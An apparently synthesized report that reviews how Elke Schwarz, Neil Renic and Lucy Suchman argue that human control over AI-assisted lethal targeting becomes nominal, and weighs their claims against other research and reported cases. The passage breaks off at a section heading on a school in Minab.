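# Elke Schwarz, Neil Renic and Lucy Suchman on why human control over lethal AI becomes nominal

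## What does it mean to say that human control over a weapon is only nominal?

Many armed forces that use AI to find and attack targets promise that a person will stay in control. That control is nominal when the person formally approves an attack without the time, knowledge or standing to judge it. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, studies how military technology affects moral thinking. She and Neil Renic wrote "Crimes of Dispassion", an article about killing organised by classification and procedure. In *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a collection for the Australian Army, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic ask whether operators can remain anything more than "morally inert actioning devices". Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies how people work with machines, doubts that the person approving a strike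 can know who the target is. This report uses "nominal control" as a label for the worry they share.

A weapon that nobody controls is a different case, and one has now been reported. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported on 24 August that AI alone had guided the drone that killed them. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a digest of that report, the drones carried cameras but no antennas, and the six or so flying together sent no radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside, with stored images of the terrain and code for recognising certain kinds of target. They believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and that the drone then chose its own target there, perhaps a propane tank. It hit a wall and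 exploded before reaching that target, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, who belong to one side of the war, though the newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two wrecked drones of the same kind. A person did pick the petrol station, but once the drone was on its way, nobody could see who was running past or call it off.

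A drone like this is a lethal autonomous weapon system, a weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. AI targeting support is software that proposes or ranks targets but leaves a person to approve the attack. Schwarz drew this distinction when she told Whittaker, in *Elke Schwarz*, an interview for the magazine TANK, that Israel's targeting programs in Gaza are not autonomous weapons but "systems that marginalise human agency".

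Military writers usually describe a person's position in relation to a "loop". A human in the loop must approve each attack, a human on the loop can only supervise and interrupt, and a human out of the loop has no part once the weapon is active. These terms specify where a person comes in the sequence of steps, but not what the person can see or how long they have to look, so someone who presses "approve" after a few seconds, based on a score, still counts as being in the loop.

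Advocates of "meaningful human control" therefore argue that a decision to use force is a person's own only if that person has enough information, time and power to intervene. Information matters partly because the laws of war allow armed forces to attack combatants but not civilians, a rule known as the principle of distinction, and people cannot apply that rule to someone they cannot identify.

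Even a person who has the information may not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice and to overlook, or not look for, evidence against it. In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, Schwarz takes the idea from the engineer Missy Cummings, who adds that time pressure can make the bias worse. Cummings also says that computer aids can lead to a loss of situational awareness, the military term for perceiving one's surroundings, understanding them and anticipating what comes next.

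### The argument of *Death Machines*

Automation bias affects a person at a screen, but Schwarz's larger claim is about what has already happened to the moral question before that person sits down. Schwarz's *Death Machines* (2018) begins with a theory of politics rather than with weapons.

Biopolitics here means politics concerned mainly with biological life, that is, with keeping a population alive, healthy and safe. Most readers know the word from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. Schwarz bases her version on the work of the German-American political theorist Hannah Arendt, a project she began in her doctoral thesis, *The biopolitical condition* (2013). Arendt distinguished free action among people who differ from one another, which she thought was politics proper, from the mere administration of life. Politics proper needs room for uncertainty and risk, and she judged that modern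 societies had given up that room for the sake of efficient survival. *Book Review* (2018), written for Drone Wars, a British group that scrutinises armed drones, treats this as the background to the rest of Schwarz's book.

If politics exists to keep a body healthy, an enemy starts to look like a disease. Schwarz collects the language of American officials in the war on terror, who spoke of "rooting out the cancer of terror" and of "surgical precision". In an earlier article, *Prescription drones*, Schwarz (2015) described experts prescribing a drone strike much as a doctor prescribes a treatment, so that the killing becomes a matter for people with technical knowledge rather than for moral dispute. As with surgery, people ask whether the strike will work and how much it will harm what surrounds the target, not whether the target deserved it. Archambault (2019), in *Book Review*, takes the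 book's central point to be that people no longer ask whether killing can be justified, only how to do it more effectively.

Schwarz calls the result "ethics as technics", ethics reduced to a problem with a computable answer. Software estimates how many people a strike will kill, and planners compare the estimate with an acceptable level. This leaves out harms that are hard to count. Archambault's examples include psychological injury, lost limbs, the effect on social life of drones flying overhead, and the destruction of property with symbolic value. People also come to regard themselves as the unreliable part of the arrangement. Drone Wars' reviewer points to Schwarz's discussion of signature strikes, in which a force attacks people because their behaviour fits a pattern, often without knowing their names.

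Suppose an officer must approve a strike, and the screen shows an estimate of four civilian deaths against a permitted limit of five. The officer can check that four is less than five, and can perhaps ask where the estimate came from. The screen doesn't show whether five was a decent limit, or whether anyone should be killing the target at all. Either someone settled those questions earlier or no one did. Another ten minutes would not help the officer much, because the procedure has no place for the officer's answers to them.

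A good reply to this is that if a war is going to happen anyway, how to kill fewer bystanders is a serious moral question, and much of the law of war tries to answer it. Drone Wars' reviewer anticipates this reply and says that Schwarz wants to question the assumption that the war is inevitable. That is fair, but her evidence that people have stopped asking whether to use force at all is mostly about language. Metaphors show how officials defended strikes in public, but they are much weaker evidence of how officials decided on them. Someone who says "surgical" at a press conference may have spent weeks arguing over whether to strike at all.

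Archambault admires the book but has a different complaint. More than half the book is about Arendt, so the discussion of weapons comes late, and it offers few specifics. Schwarz moves between fully autonomous weapons, robots working alongside soldiers and remotely piloted drones, and she says little about what people do with any of them. Archambault also offers a defence, which is that on Schwarz's own view, debating the particular ethics of each system already accepts the frame she rejects. That defence works better for a critique of modern politics than for a claim about control, because these systems differ in what they leave the person to do. For example, a pilot who watches a house for hours has a different job from an officer who approves names on a list.

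### From the reader of Arendt to the person at the interface

Her later work partly addresses this. In "Silicon Valley Goes to War", Schwarz names real examples, including the US Army's ATLAS, the Pentagon's Project Maven and a Reaper drone with a pod that lets it find and track a target, then propose it to the operator. She also asks what happens to that operator, drawing on Günther Anders, a German philosopher and Arendt's first husband, who was already writing about computers in 1956.

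Anders thought that modern people suffer from "Promethean shame". They can repair and improve their products but not themselves, so they feel inferior to what they have made and begin to measure themselves by it. He also described a "Promethean gap" between what people can produce and what they can imagine, so that the larger a technology's effects, the harder it is to feel responsible for them. Schwarz stresses in *Technological Totalitarianism*, her essay on Anders for Political Theology, that he never excused the people who go along with this. In the article she borrows his word *mitmaschinell*, "co-machinistic", for a person who has adopted the machine's standards of speed and optimisation, and argues that such a person loses skill as a moral agent.

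Schwarz disagrees with the instrumental view of technology, which holds that a technology is a neutral tool and its user remains in charge. This view is common even among critics of military AI. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) warns that AI targeting reduces civilians to data points, but still calls an AI system "just a tool", whose legal and moral use is up to humans. Schwarz would agree that humans must answer for how the tool is used, but she doubts that a person surrounded by screens and prompts can simply stand back and decide how to use them.

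Schwarz's best example is the "ethical governor", software that the roboticists Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam proposed for armed unmanned systems. It checks a possible attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, then shows the operator whether permission to fire is granted or denied. A "More Info" tab gives the reason for a refusal. Two operators together can override the verdict by entering a key, which the designers say keeps responsibility with a human. Schwarz objects that the governor could not warn anyone that the system had mistaken a soldier laying down his weapon for a legitimate target, or that somebody had set the acceptable number of civilian deaths too high. The operator, who knows little about the scene beyond what the governor displays, would take the blame.

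She is less convincing when she reads the title of Arkin and Ulam's paper, "Overriding Ethical Constraints in Lethal Autonomous Systems", as a sign that they see ethics as an obstacle for engineers to remove. To an engineer, a constraint is something the design has to respect, and a crude check that sometimes refuses permission may be better than no check. The narrower objection that still holds, and the one that matters for control, is that the override attributes the decision to a person without giving that person any new means of judging it.

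Schwarz's article therefore partly answers Archambault's complaint. It discusses real systems and a real interface, but its evidence about how interfaces shape their users comes mostly from phones and video games. Schwarz concedes that there is too little research on military interfaces and says it is "not a stretch" to apply the findings to them. She may be right, but soldiers have training, legal advisers and superiors, which phone users don't, and researchers would have to measure how much difference that makes.

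### Responsibility as compliance

By 2025 Schwarz had extended the charge to moral philosophy. *On the new demise of ethics* traces the trouble to cybernetics, the science of feedback and control that took off after the Second World War and that treats people and machines alike as processors of information. Schwarz sees the same style of thought in the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one, and in military calculations of "collateral damage". She argues that such reasoning turns everyone involved into objects. The people who may die become data points, and whoever administers the calculation becomes a working part of the data system.

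Schwarz's criticism of the trolley problem is too quick. Many people who would divert the trolley refuse to push a man off a footbridge to stop it, although both acts kill one person to save five, and philosophers have used this pair of cases to argue that counting lives is not enough. Schwarz partly grants this when she accepts that Philippa Foot, who devised the problem, did not mean it as a formula. In "Silicon Valley Goes to War", she had already defended it against the Moral Machine, an online game in which players made nearly 40 million choices about whom a driverless car should kill. The game is a better example for her argument because it is easy to mistake its tally of preferences for ethics, even though its designers warned policymakers against simply following the results.

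She wants to protect moral agency, the capacity to understand an act, choose it and answer for it. In the 2025 chapter she emphasizes answering for it. Moral agents take responsibility in relation to other people, and need room to think about those people's position as well as their own. She asks those who wage war with AI to consider "maximally restrictive" ideas about violence and to get into the habit of seeing humans as humans, not as objects on an interface. She does not explain how a targeting cell would acquire that habit, or how anyone would check that it had.

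Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, an essay of 28 September, applies the same idea to "responsible AI", the label governments and companies use for efforts to build responsibility into the design, testing and use of military systems. She calls these efforts important but objects that they centre on whether a system complies with the laws of war and other legal requirements, when lawful acts are not always ethical. The word "responsibility" comes from the Latin for pledging something in return, so for Schwarz it names a relation in which one person answers to another who is affected by the use of force. A system can pass every legal and technical test without anyone having answered in this way to the people it helps to kill.

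Some people inside defence institutions make a similar argument. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from an American defence institute, warns that ethical conduct in war "cannot be reduced to technical compliance" and distinguishes being able to trace a decision from being accountable for it. Others share the diagnosis but still propose procedural remedies. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, Chateigner (2026) asks whether the conditions for responsible human judgement can survive once armies delegate critical functions to opaque algorithms, a question Schwarz could have asked. He proposes a framework of named accountability roles, audits against undisclosed benchmarks, thresholds for deployment and a NATO evaluation standard. From a study of eight cases between 1988 and 2025, he concludes that each measure addresses a known kind of failure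 but that none is enough alone.

Schwarz's argument gives no reason to refuse any of these measures. Secret benchmarks might keep a bad system out of service, and that would save lives. Her worry applies to the named roles. An inquiry could call the officer who held one, and that officer could truthfully report following every step of the procedure, despite never having been in a position to judge the strike.

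## How do speed, machine authority and routine take the judgement out of a decision to kill?

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), Schwarz asked what keeps an officer like this from judging. She was writing about AI weapons that still leave a person some part in the attack, such as the US Army's ATLAS, which gives the crew of a ground vehicle a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. The governments debating such weapons at the United Nations largely agree that a person should keep meaningful or appropriate control over them, but Schwarz doubts that anyone can.

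### Three limits on the operator

Her doubt begins with the instrumental view of technology, which she grants is common sense. Someone who fires a rifle controls it and answers for the shot, so if every weapon is like a rifle, someone can always be held accountable. She argues that AI fits this view badly, partly because engineers who train a neural network specify the result they want but not how the network should reach it. One of the programmers of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, said that its moves were "out of our hands". The screen also shapes how operators understand the situation before they decide anything.

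That alone doesn't prove a loss of control, since a map and a briefing also shape what an officer sees, so Schwarz needs a standard for when influence becomes too much. She draws three conditions from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza (2012), who tie moral responsibility to a kind of control they call guidance control. Their account appears in *Taking Responsibility*, a chapter of a book they first published in 1998. Moral agents must see themselves as responsible, as people others have expectations of. They must know enough, including what outcomes they can reasonably foresee. And the way they reach the decision must be their own, free of duress and undue influence.

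She then describes three limits on the operator. It is fairly clear which condition each limit threatens most, though she doesn't pair them one by one.

Cognitive limits threaten the operator's ownership of the decision. Schwarz relies on the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who distinguishes the deliberative reasoning people need for weighty choices from the automatic reasoning that gets them through an ordinary day. Automatic reasoning is quick because people suppress doubt, fit fragments into a familiar story and ignore missing evidence. The faster and more autonomous the system, the more likely the operator is to reason this way, and automation bias increases that likelihood.

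Suchman suggests why operators defer to the machine. People can't see inside one another's heads, so they make sense of what others do by assuming an intention behind it. They assume the same of a machine whose workings they can't see. They treat its collection of parts as one thing with a purpose, take for granted that its design is rational, and come to see it as the expert and themselves as novices. An operator who sees the machine this way still formally makes the choice, but nobody in the room did the reasoning that settled it.

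Schwarz argues that training may not be enough for operators to catch an AI system's failures. They need experience to build a mental model of how the system behaves, but AI systems depend on frequent software updates and adjustments, so the system an operator has learned may no longer be the one in use. How much this matters depends on how often an army updates its weapons and whether the updates change how the weapons fail. Schwarz gives no figures for any weapon in service. An army could freeze one version for the length of a deployment and accept somewhat worse performance.

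The epistemic limit threatens the condition of knowing enough, because operators can't follow how the system reached its output. Schwarz gives the example of a neural network that learned to tell wolves from dogs by the background of the picture, because the wolves in its training pictures tended to stand in snow. She adds that if a human commander orders a strike that looks prejudiced, a subordinate knows something of the commander's background and leanings and may have grounds to object, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about a classifier.

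The wolf example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a paper by the computer scientists Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, and the original experiment is less bleak than Schwarz's use of it. They deliberately trained a bad classifier, using 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Then they showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow as something it might be using. After the students saw the same pictures with an explanation of each prediction, only three still trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

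More than a third of a technically trained group trusted a broken system after seeing its mistakes, which supports Schwarz's argument, but a simple explanation then corrected most of that misplaced trust. However, the students were not under fire, and the researchers had asked them directly whether the system deserved trust. The flaw was also easy for anyone to see once it was pointed out, whereas a score compiled from many kinds of data about a person may contain nothing as easy to recognise as snow.

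Time is the most familiar limit. Ship defences such as Phalanx and SeaRAM complete an engagement within seconds, too fast for anyone to deliberate. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people might not know until too late when to switch off a machine that works faster than they do. Schwarz adds that a system that predicts events and recommends responses creates urgency even without a deadline. Operators in a hurry have less time to meet any of the conditions. They may never come to see themselves as responsible, because deciding to kill feels like answering a prompt.

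### Can someone else exercise the control earlier?

Phalanx also supports the other side. A captain has no time to think about an incoming missile, but may have had hours to decide whether to switch the system on, in open sea with no airliners nearby. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from the same theory of responsibility as Schwarz and conclude that designers can build human control even into a weapon that attacks without anyone approving the shot.

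Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control has two parts. First, the process that leads to an action must respond to reasons, so that in a wide enough range of situations it would recognise a strong reason to hold back and would hold back. Someone whose agoraphobia stops them from going outside to rescue a person in the street fails this test, even though they know what ought to happen. Second, the process must be the agent's own, meaning that the agent has taken responsibility for it. The pages Schwarz cites from Fischer and Ravizza deal only with the second part, ownership. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use both parts and widen the process to include the weapon, its interface and the people around it as well as the operator's mind.

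Their "tracking" condition adapts responsiveness to reasons. They borrow the word from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which people know something only if they would have believed otherwise had the facts been otherwise. Suppose that a system reports whether there are children at a target. It tracks that fact if both of these hold:

- If there were children at the target, the system would report children.
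- If there were no children at the target, the system would not report any.

The system's behaviour must also follow the moral reasons of the relevant people, so that a report of children changes the attack in the way those people would want. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also use the wolf classifier as an example of failed tracking. It classified its pictures well, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A probabilistic system can still meet the tracking requirement if it is reliable enough for its purpose, but somebody has to decide how reliable that is.

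The "tracing" condition adapts ownership. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for what it does. This person need not be present when the system acts. A drunk driver who can no longer steer is still responsible for the crash, because the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. The condition rules out splitting the two kinds of understanding between people. The philosophers imagine an organisation whose programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in that organisation controls the weapon, even if everyone in it is conscientious.

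This way of thinking continues in *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on drone swarms in emergencies. The paper holds that meaningful control "does not require a human to direct every drone movement" but does require people and institutions to control the mission's purpose, the limits on where and how the drones operate, and any classification that matters morally.

In practice, the two accounts reached similar conclusions about the weapons of their time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought the robots of 2018 failed the tracking condition and doubted that commanders could meet the tracing condition. A general would have to judge, among many other things, whether the weapon could obey the law in the particular place where it was used, whether staff could switch it off in time and whether the enemy could take it over.

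They disagree about who has to exercise the control, and when. Schwarz looks for moral agency in the operator at the moment of decision, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow someone else to have supplied it earlier. If they are right, the temporal limit matters much less, because a designer or a planning staff can deliberate for months, and the cognitive limit weakens too. But the epistemic limit shifts, along with the responsibility, to the people who build the system, since they can't fully foresee what a system that learns will do in a place as varied as a war zone. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) finds both conditions harder to meet for AI agents than was anticipated when they were first formulated. A system can follow the reasons closest to its task perfectly and still fail to serve the larger reasons behind them.

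Better engineering would not settle the rest of the disagreement. Following the philosopher Alexander Leveringhaus, Schwarz values the human capacity for mercy, as when a soldier who may lawfully shoot sees the enemy and decides not to. A planner can write many exceptions into a system in advance, but can hardly take pity on someone nobody has seen yet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has it under meaningful control. They say such control is necessary for acceptable use but not sufficient. Their account ensures that someone can fairly be blamed for an attack, but Schwarz also wants someone who can still decide against it.

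For a gun that shoots down missiles at sea, their account seems better, because there is no one to spare. Their account is much less reassuring when the targets are people in a city. Military incentives also work against the restrictions it depends on. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which proposes replacing the idea of control with command, calls it seemingly paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then limit them to satisfy requirements for human control.

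### Killing without anger

Many defenders of autonomous weapons would say that Schwarz has picked the wrong human quality, since soldiers sometimes show mercy but also take revenge. According to the writer Paul Scharre's summary, Arkin, one of the designers of the ethical governor, thinks machines would not get angry or scared and could stop killing the moment it ceased to be lawful. *War criminality* (2022), a paper by Article 36, a campaign group that wants to prohibit some of these weapons, quotes this summary. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, another defender, replied to Schwarz and Renic in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

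Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, argue that many of the worst atrocities were cold and orderly, though they concede that soldiers also commit atrocities out of rage and fear. In the Second Boer War the British swept the country in drives organised like a sporting shoot, and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. In the Nazi camps the SS sorted prisoners by coloured triangles sewn to their uniforms. Renic and Schwarz object to killing in which calculation, classification and optimisation become paramount. They accept that some systems are unobjectionable, and point out that the laws of war are themselves standardised rules.

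Their most useful case is Vietnam. Robert McNamara, who had run the Ford Motor Company before he became US secretary of defense, believed that with enough data he could make war rational and controllable. The key measure was the body count, so American forces were under orders to kill as many suspected enemies as possible. Anyone wearing a conical hat or the loose clothes that soldiers called "black pajamas" could be treated as a suspect. Despite this counting, estimates of violent deaths among the Vietnamese still range from 1.1 million to 3.8 million.

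Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how ordinary people come to take part in such things. In 1973, Kelman named three processes that weaken people's normal inhibitions against killing.

Authorisation means that a legitimate authority approves violence, which lets the people who carry it out leave the moral judgement to that authority. In Vietnam the demand for bodies came from the top. Renic and Schwarz argue that with an autonomous weapon the authority comes instead from the machine's apparent neutrality and superiority, so a general can defer to it as readily as a private can.

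Routinisation breaks killing into tasks, so people make fewer decisions and attend to the details of the job rather than its meaning. American officials first justified drone strikes as aimed at confirmed terrorists "at the highest level", but the journalist Ryan Devereaux later described the targets as "a never-ending stream of nobodies". Barack Obama said that the machinery had become too easy to use and that he had imposed reforms. With autonomous weapons, Renic and Schwarz argue, one group writes the software, another sets the parameters and a third activates the weapon, and there may be no point at which anyone has to stop over a doubtful case. They think doubt about who someone is leaves room for ethical reasoning, and that little of this room remains when a weapon attacks once a score passes a threshold.

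Dehumanisation deprives victims of their standing as people. An American intelligence source said that analysts in the drone programme called a person they were following a "selector" and eventually stopped using the person's name. Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons take this further because the software never recognises its target as a person. It matches pixels and other data against a category with some degree of confidence, and the person it matches cannot contest the result.

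Renic and Schwarz therefore describe harm to both the victims and the people who kill them. A missile does the same thing to a body whoever or whatever selected the target, so the distinctive wrong to the victim lies in the process, which cannot assess whether it is permissible to kill this person. For the people who do the killing, the harm is a loss of agency, which Kelman thought happens when people obey without question and lose themselves in routine. Renic and Schwarz connect this to Anders's idea of "technification", in which people come to function as parts of a technical system. The two harms reinforce each other, because a victim of mistaken identity depends on someone in the process being able to notice the mistake and willing to refuse.

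### Do similar processes lead to similar results?

Renic and Schwarz deny that autonomous weapons are morally close to the mass killing of the twentieth century. They place systematic violence on a spectrum from the unproblematic to the genocidal, and claim only that there is an "echo" of the past in the present. The disclaimer is fair and necessary, but it leaves open whether the resemblance can be used to predict anything.

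One reason for doubt is that nearly all the cases they chose ended in atrocity or something near it. Testing whether orderly procedure leads to cruelty would also require cases where it held soldiers back. Rules of engagement, for example, also rest on authority and become routine. In Vietnam, much of the damage seems to have come from a system that rewarded body counts and defined the enemy loosely. An equally bureaucratic army that rewarded correct identification might have killed far fewer people. Kelman's theory allows for this, because his three processes remove inhibitions, but something else has to supply the reason for killing on a large scale.

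The drone programme only partly fits the theory. In a footnote, Renic and Schwarz say that the dehumanisation worked mainly at the level of policy rather than combat, and that many accounts describe how intimate and distressing the strikes were for the crews. In 2021 Schwarz had also cited post-traumatic stress among drone operators. Evidently, not everyone who killed through a highly technical system became numb. But those crews had watched their targets, sometimes closely, and operators of an autonomous weapon would not. The case supports the claim that routine corrupts those who choose targets from a distance, but it offers little evidence about operators who see almost nothing.

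Experiments complicate the claim about dehumanisation. *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Valdesolo, Graham and Rai, 2018) reports five experiments in which seeing victims as less than human made people readier to accept harm that served some other end, but not harm they thought the victims deserved. According to a Behavioral Scientist article on this research, *Our Enemies Are Human. That’s Why We Want To Kill Them*, seeing terrorists as less human did not predict support for drone strikes against them. But people asked to imagine harming a man for money were more willing when he was described only as a "man", without his name, looks or personality.

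This supports Renic and Schwarz more than it undermines them, since they are writing about killing done without passion. It suggests that dehumanisation matters less for the hated enemy than for the bystander, or for someone put in a category by accident. But imagining harm in an experiment is very different from approving a strike. The evidence for a stronger effect also concerns a cruder kind of dehumanisation than classification by software. *The uniquely powerful impact of explicit, blatant dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025) studies people who openly deny that another group is human. Even there, researchers worry that intense dislike explains much of the result, and software that matches a face to a category has no such dislike.

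Shared features of process are a reason to expect that people will have fewer chances to refuse. They are not enough to predict more deaths, which also depend on an army's aims, how it sets its thresholds and how many targets it can now attack. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz asks whether present practice is "likely to propel us into a more violent future". History can make that fear reasonable, but answering the question requires evidence about the new systems.

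Judging these systems also requires comparing them with what soldiers do without them. Renic and Schwarz note that human misidentification accounted for close to half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan. Soldiers can mistake a civilian for a fighter without acting from hot rage or cold routine. A machine that made this mistake less often could save lives even if Renic and Schwarz are right about everything else, so it matters a good deal whether the machine, or the person reading its output, can tell civilians from fighters.

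## Can the person approving a strike know who the target is?

The principle of distinction depends on situational awareness, because soldiers can't spare civilians they don't recognise. The most cited definition comes from Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, who in 1995 divided it into perception, comprehension and projection. Suppose an officer watching a drone's video feed perceives a pickup truck, takes it to belong to a militia and expects it to drive towards a patrol. The officer can confirm from the video that there is a truck, but usually can't tell whether it belongs to the militia, which matters far more to whether an attack is lawful.

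In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), Suchman objects that military doctrine assumes the facts of a situation are already there to be discovered. On this view, the "fog of war" hides those facts, and more sensors and better analysis will clear it. Suchman draws instead on the theorist Karen Barad, who uses "apparatus" for the arrangements, observer included, through which things become distinguishable. For Suchman, a targeting system is such an apparatus because its sensors, categories and routines help produce the "threat" it reports.

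*Tracking and Targeting* (Suchman, Follis and Weber, 2017) examines the video of a July 2007 attack in Baghdad, in which the crew of a US Apache helicopter mistook the cameras on two Reuters journalists' shoulders for weapons. When a van stopped for a wounded man, the crew reported a black vehicle of a kind they associated with insurgents, "possibly picking up bodies and weapons". The van was blue, and the driver was taking his two small children to visit a cousin. The crew got permission to fire, fatally wounded the father and injured the children. Ethan McCord, an infantryman who reached the van, later said that the rules of engagement let soldiers fire on anyone who made them feel threatened. Under such a rule, whether someone is a target depends partly on a soldier's fear. The crew did have some reason to see danger, since the video also seems to show an AK-47, and McCord made out what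 looked like a rocket launcher.

Something similar can happen in an organisation even when fear plays no part. Suchman cites Jon Lindsay's account of a Navy special operations task force he served with in Iraq's Anbar province. The unit had a mandate to produce targets, and its procedures produced them while confirming what its members already believed about the province.

Suchman sometimes goes further and questions whether categories such as "militant" exist at all before someone applies them. That claim is too strong, and it undermines her own argument. If nothing apart from the targeting system made someone a civilian, nobody could say that the helicopter crew had made a mistake. But they had, because the journalists were carrying cameras. Her argument needs only the weaker claim that the facts exist but the system strongly influences which of them anyone looks for.

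### A precise hit on the wrong target

In the 2020 article, Suchman distinguishes between a weapon's accuracy in hitting a designated target and the accuracy of the designation itself, which depends on whether the target is what someone took it to be. She argues that military claims about precision confuse the two, treating evidence that missiles hit their targets as evidence that the targets were correctly identified.

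She builds on *Inventing Accuracy*, Donald Mackenzie's 1990 history of nuclear missile guidance, in which accuracy meant that a missile fired from thousands of miles away would hit its target. Critics of Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme made the related point that verifying that software meets its specification doesn't show that the specification fits the world in which the software will run.

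The difference matters because better guidance does nothing for people whom an air force has designated by mistake. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it designates 100 targets and gets 20 of them wrong. If 90 per cent of its missiles land where it aims them, it hits 72 right targets and 18 wrong ones. If better guidance raises that to 99 per cent, it hits about 79 right targets and 20 wrong ones. Better guidance may still save people nearby, which is a real gain.

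### From a journey to a suspect

When fighters wear no uniform, somebody has to designate them by other means. In 2013 Letitia Long, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, promoted a method called activity-based intelligence. She quoted Edwin Tse, a technologist at the arms company Northrop Grumman, who reasoned that where friend and enemy look alike, enemies reveal themselves by what they do. In this method, motion is the first sign of activity, and patterns of change give the context for judging intent.

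Suchman traces how this process can turn everyday activity into grounds for suspicion. A man might visit his brother every Thursday. An overhead camera records only his movement from one house to another, and software detects that movement indirectly, by measuring changes between frames of video. Repeated changes form a pattern, which analysts compare with what they consider normal for the area. Records of who phoned whom and where a phone travelled may add to it. If the pattern looks abnormal, or connects the man to someone already on a list, he becomes a suspect. The camera never captured the reason for his visits, and no later step recovers it. Suchman adds that association with a category of dangerous people can make someone an "imminent threat" without evidence that anyone is planning an attack.

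People can make this kind of mistake without much help from software. In 2010, US forces killed 23 unarmed Afghans in Uruzgan. The geographer Derek Gregory, whose account Suchman follows, describes a scattered and noisy network of air and ground forces looking for "positive identification" of a threat to American troops. The drone video made its distant viewers feel close to those troops, but the Afghans' actions remained foreign to them. The scholar Lauren Wilcox concludes that seeing more accurately is unlikely to prevent such mistakes when viewers already feel that the people on the screen are dangerous.

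The Uruzgan strike is good evidence that people fill gaps in what they see with what they expect. It is weaker evidence against automation, because people misread the situation, and defenders of automated targeting cite such failures as a reason to use machines. Suchman replies that nobody could specify situations like these in an algorithm, but she mostly asserts this rather than showing it.

Suchman was referring to Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Workers labelled 150,000 images by hand to train software to find objects in the footage, and the trial system covered 38 classes of object. Google worked on the project until its employees protested in 2018. Suchman asks what the 38 classes were, and what would make a vehicle count as an "ISIS pickup truck", a phrase from press coverage of the project.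 The public can't find out, because the Defense Department withheld all 5,000 documents about Google's part in it.

Software can learn to find pickup trucks from labelled pictures. To find trucks belonging to Islamic State, it needs labels from people who knew, or guessed, whose trucks were in the pictures. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired Google's parent company, gave another reason for doubt in 2017 when he said that terrorism is a much harder problem for machine learning than traffic because it is so rare. Jack Shanahan, the general who ran Maven, said that drawing boxes around objects and attaching coordinates was "really increasing situational awareness". It probably did help analysts perceive more, but they couldn't learn what the objects meant from boxes and coordinates. Image recognition has improved enormously since then, but even a better detector needs data that distinguishes a fighter's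 truck from a farmer's.

### What the Pakistan figures can show

Suchman's main evidence that designations go wrong is the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of people killed in American drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. Of 3,341 dead, the Bureau identified 52 as high-value targets, 534 as civilians and 190 as children. It listed the remaining 2,565, more than three-quarters, as "other".

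Many of the people counted as "other" may have been ordinary fighters, too junior to count as high-value, and the CIA may have known more about them than it published. If all of them were fighters, about 22 per cent of the dead were civilians, counting the children. If none of them were, the share was about 98 per cent. That range is too wide to serve as an error rate. But it weakens an assurance from John Brennan, Barack Obama's counterterrorism adviser, who suggested in 2012 that no earlier weapon had allowed the United States to distinguish more effectively between a terrorist and innocent civilians, because the public had no way to check his claim from these figures.

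The strikes also came before Project Maven, so the figures concern drones and human analysts. Suchman concludes that automating the analysis "can only serve to exacerbate" the problem, but the count can't show that automation would necessarily make it worse.

The analyst Larry Lewis found in 2018 that misidentification accounted for close to half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, as Renic and Schwarz acknowledge. Software might tell a camera from a rocket launcher more reliably than a frightened helicopter crew. When Suchman writes that misrecognition has no technological solution, she is wrong about mistakes of this kind, or at least has given no reason to think that machines can't reduce them.

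But people misidentify one another in more than one way. A soldier who mistakes a shovel for a rifle has made an error of perception, which a better classifier could correct. An analyst who correctly sees men loading a truck at night but wrongly concludes that they are insurgents has made an error of comprehension. Software trained on that analyst's past conclusions would repeat the error faster. A single figure for misidentification doesn't separate the two kinds of error. It also leaves out mistakes that nobody discovered, so an army that defines the enemy too broadly may never count some of the people it wrongly killed. Lewis's figure therefore weakens the case for Suchman's pessimism about recognition, but it doesn't answer her question about who decides what a threat is.

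### The school in Minab

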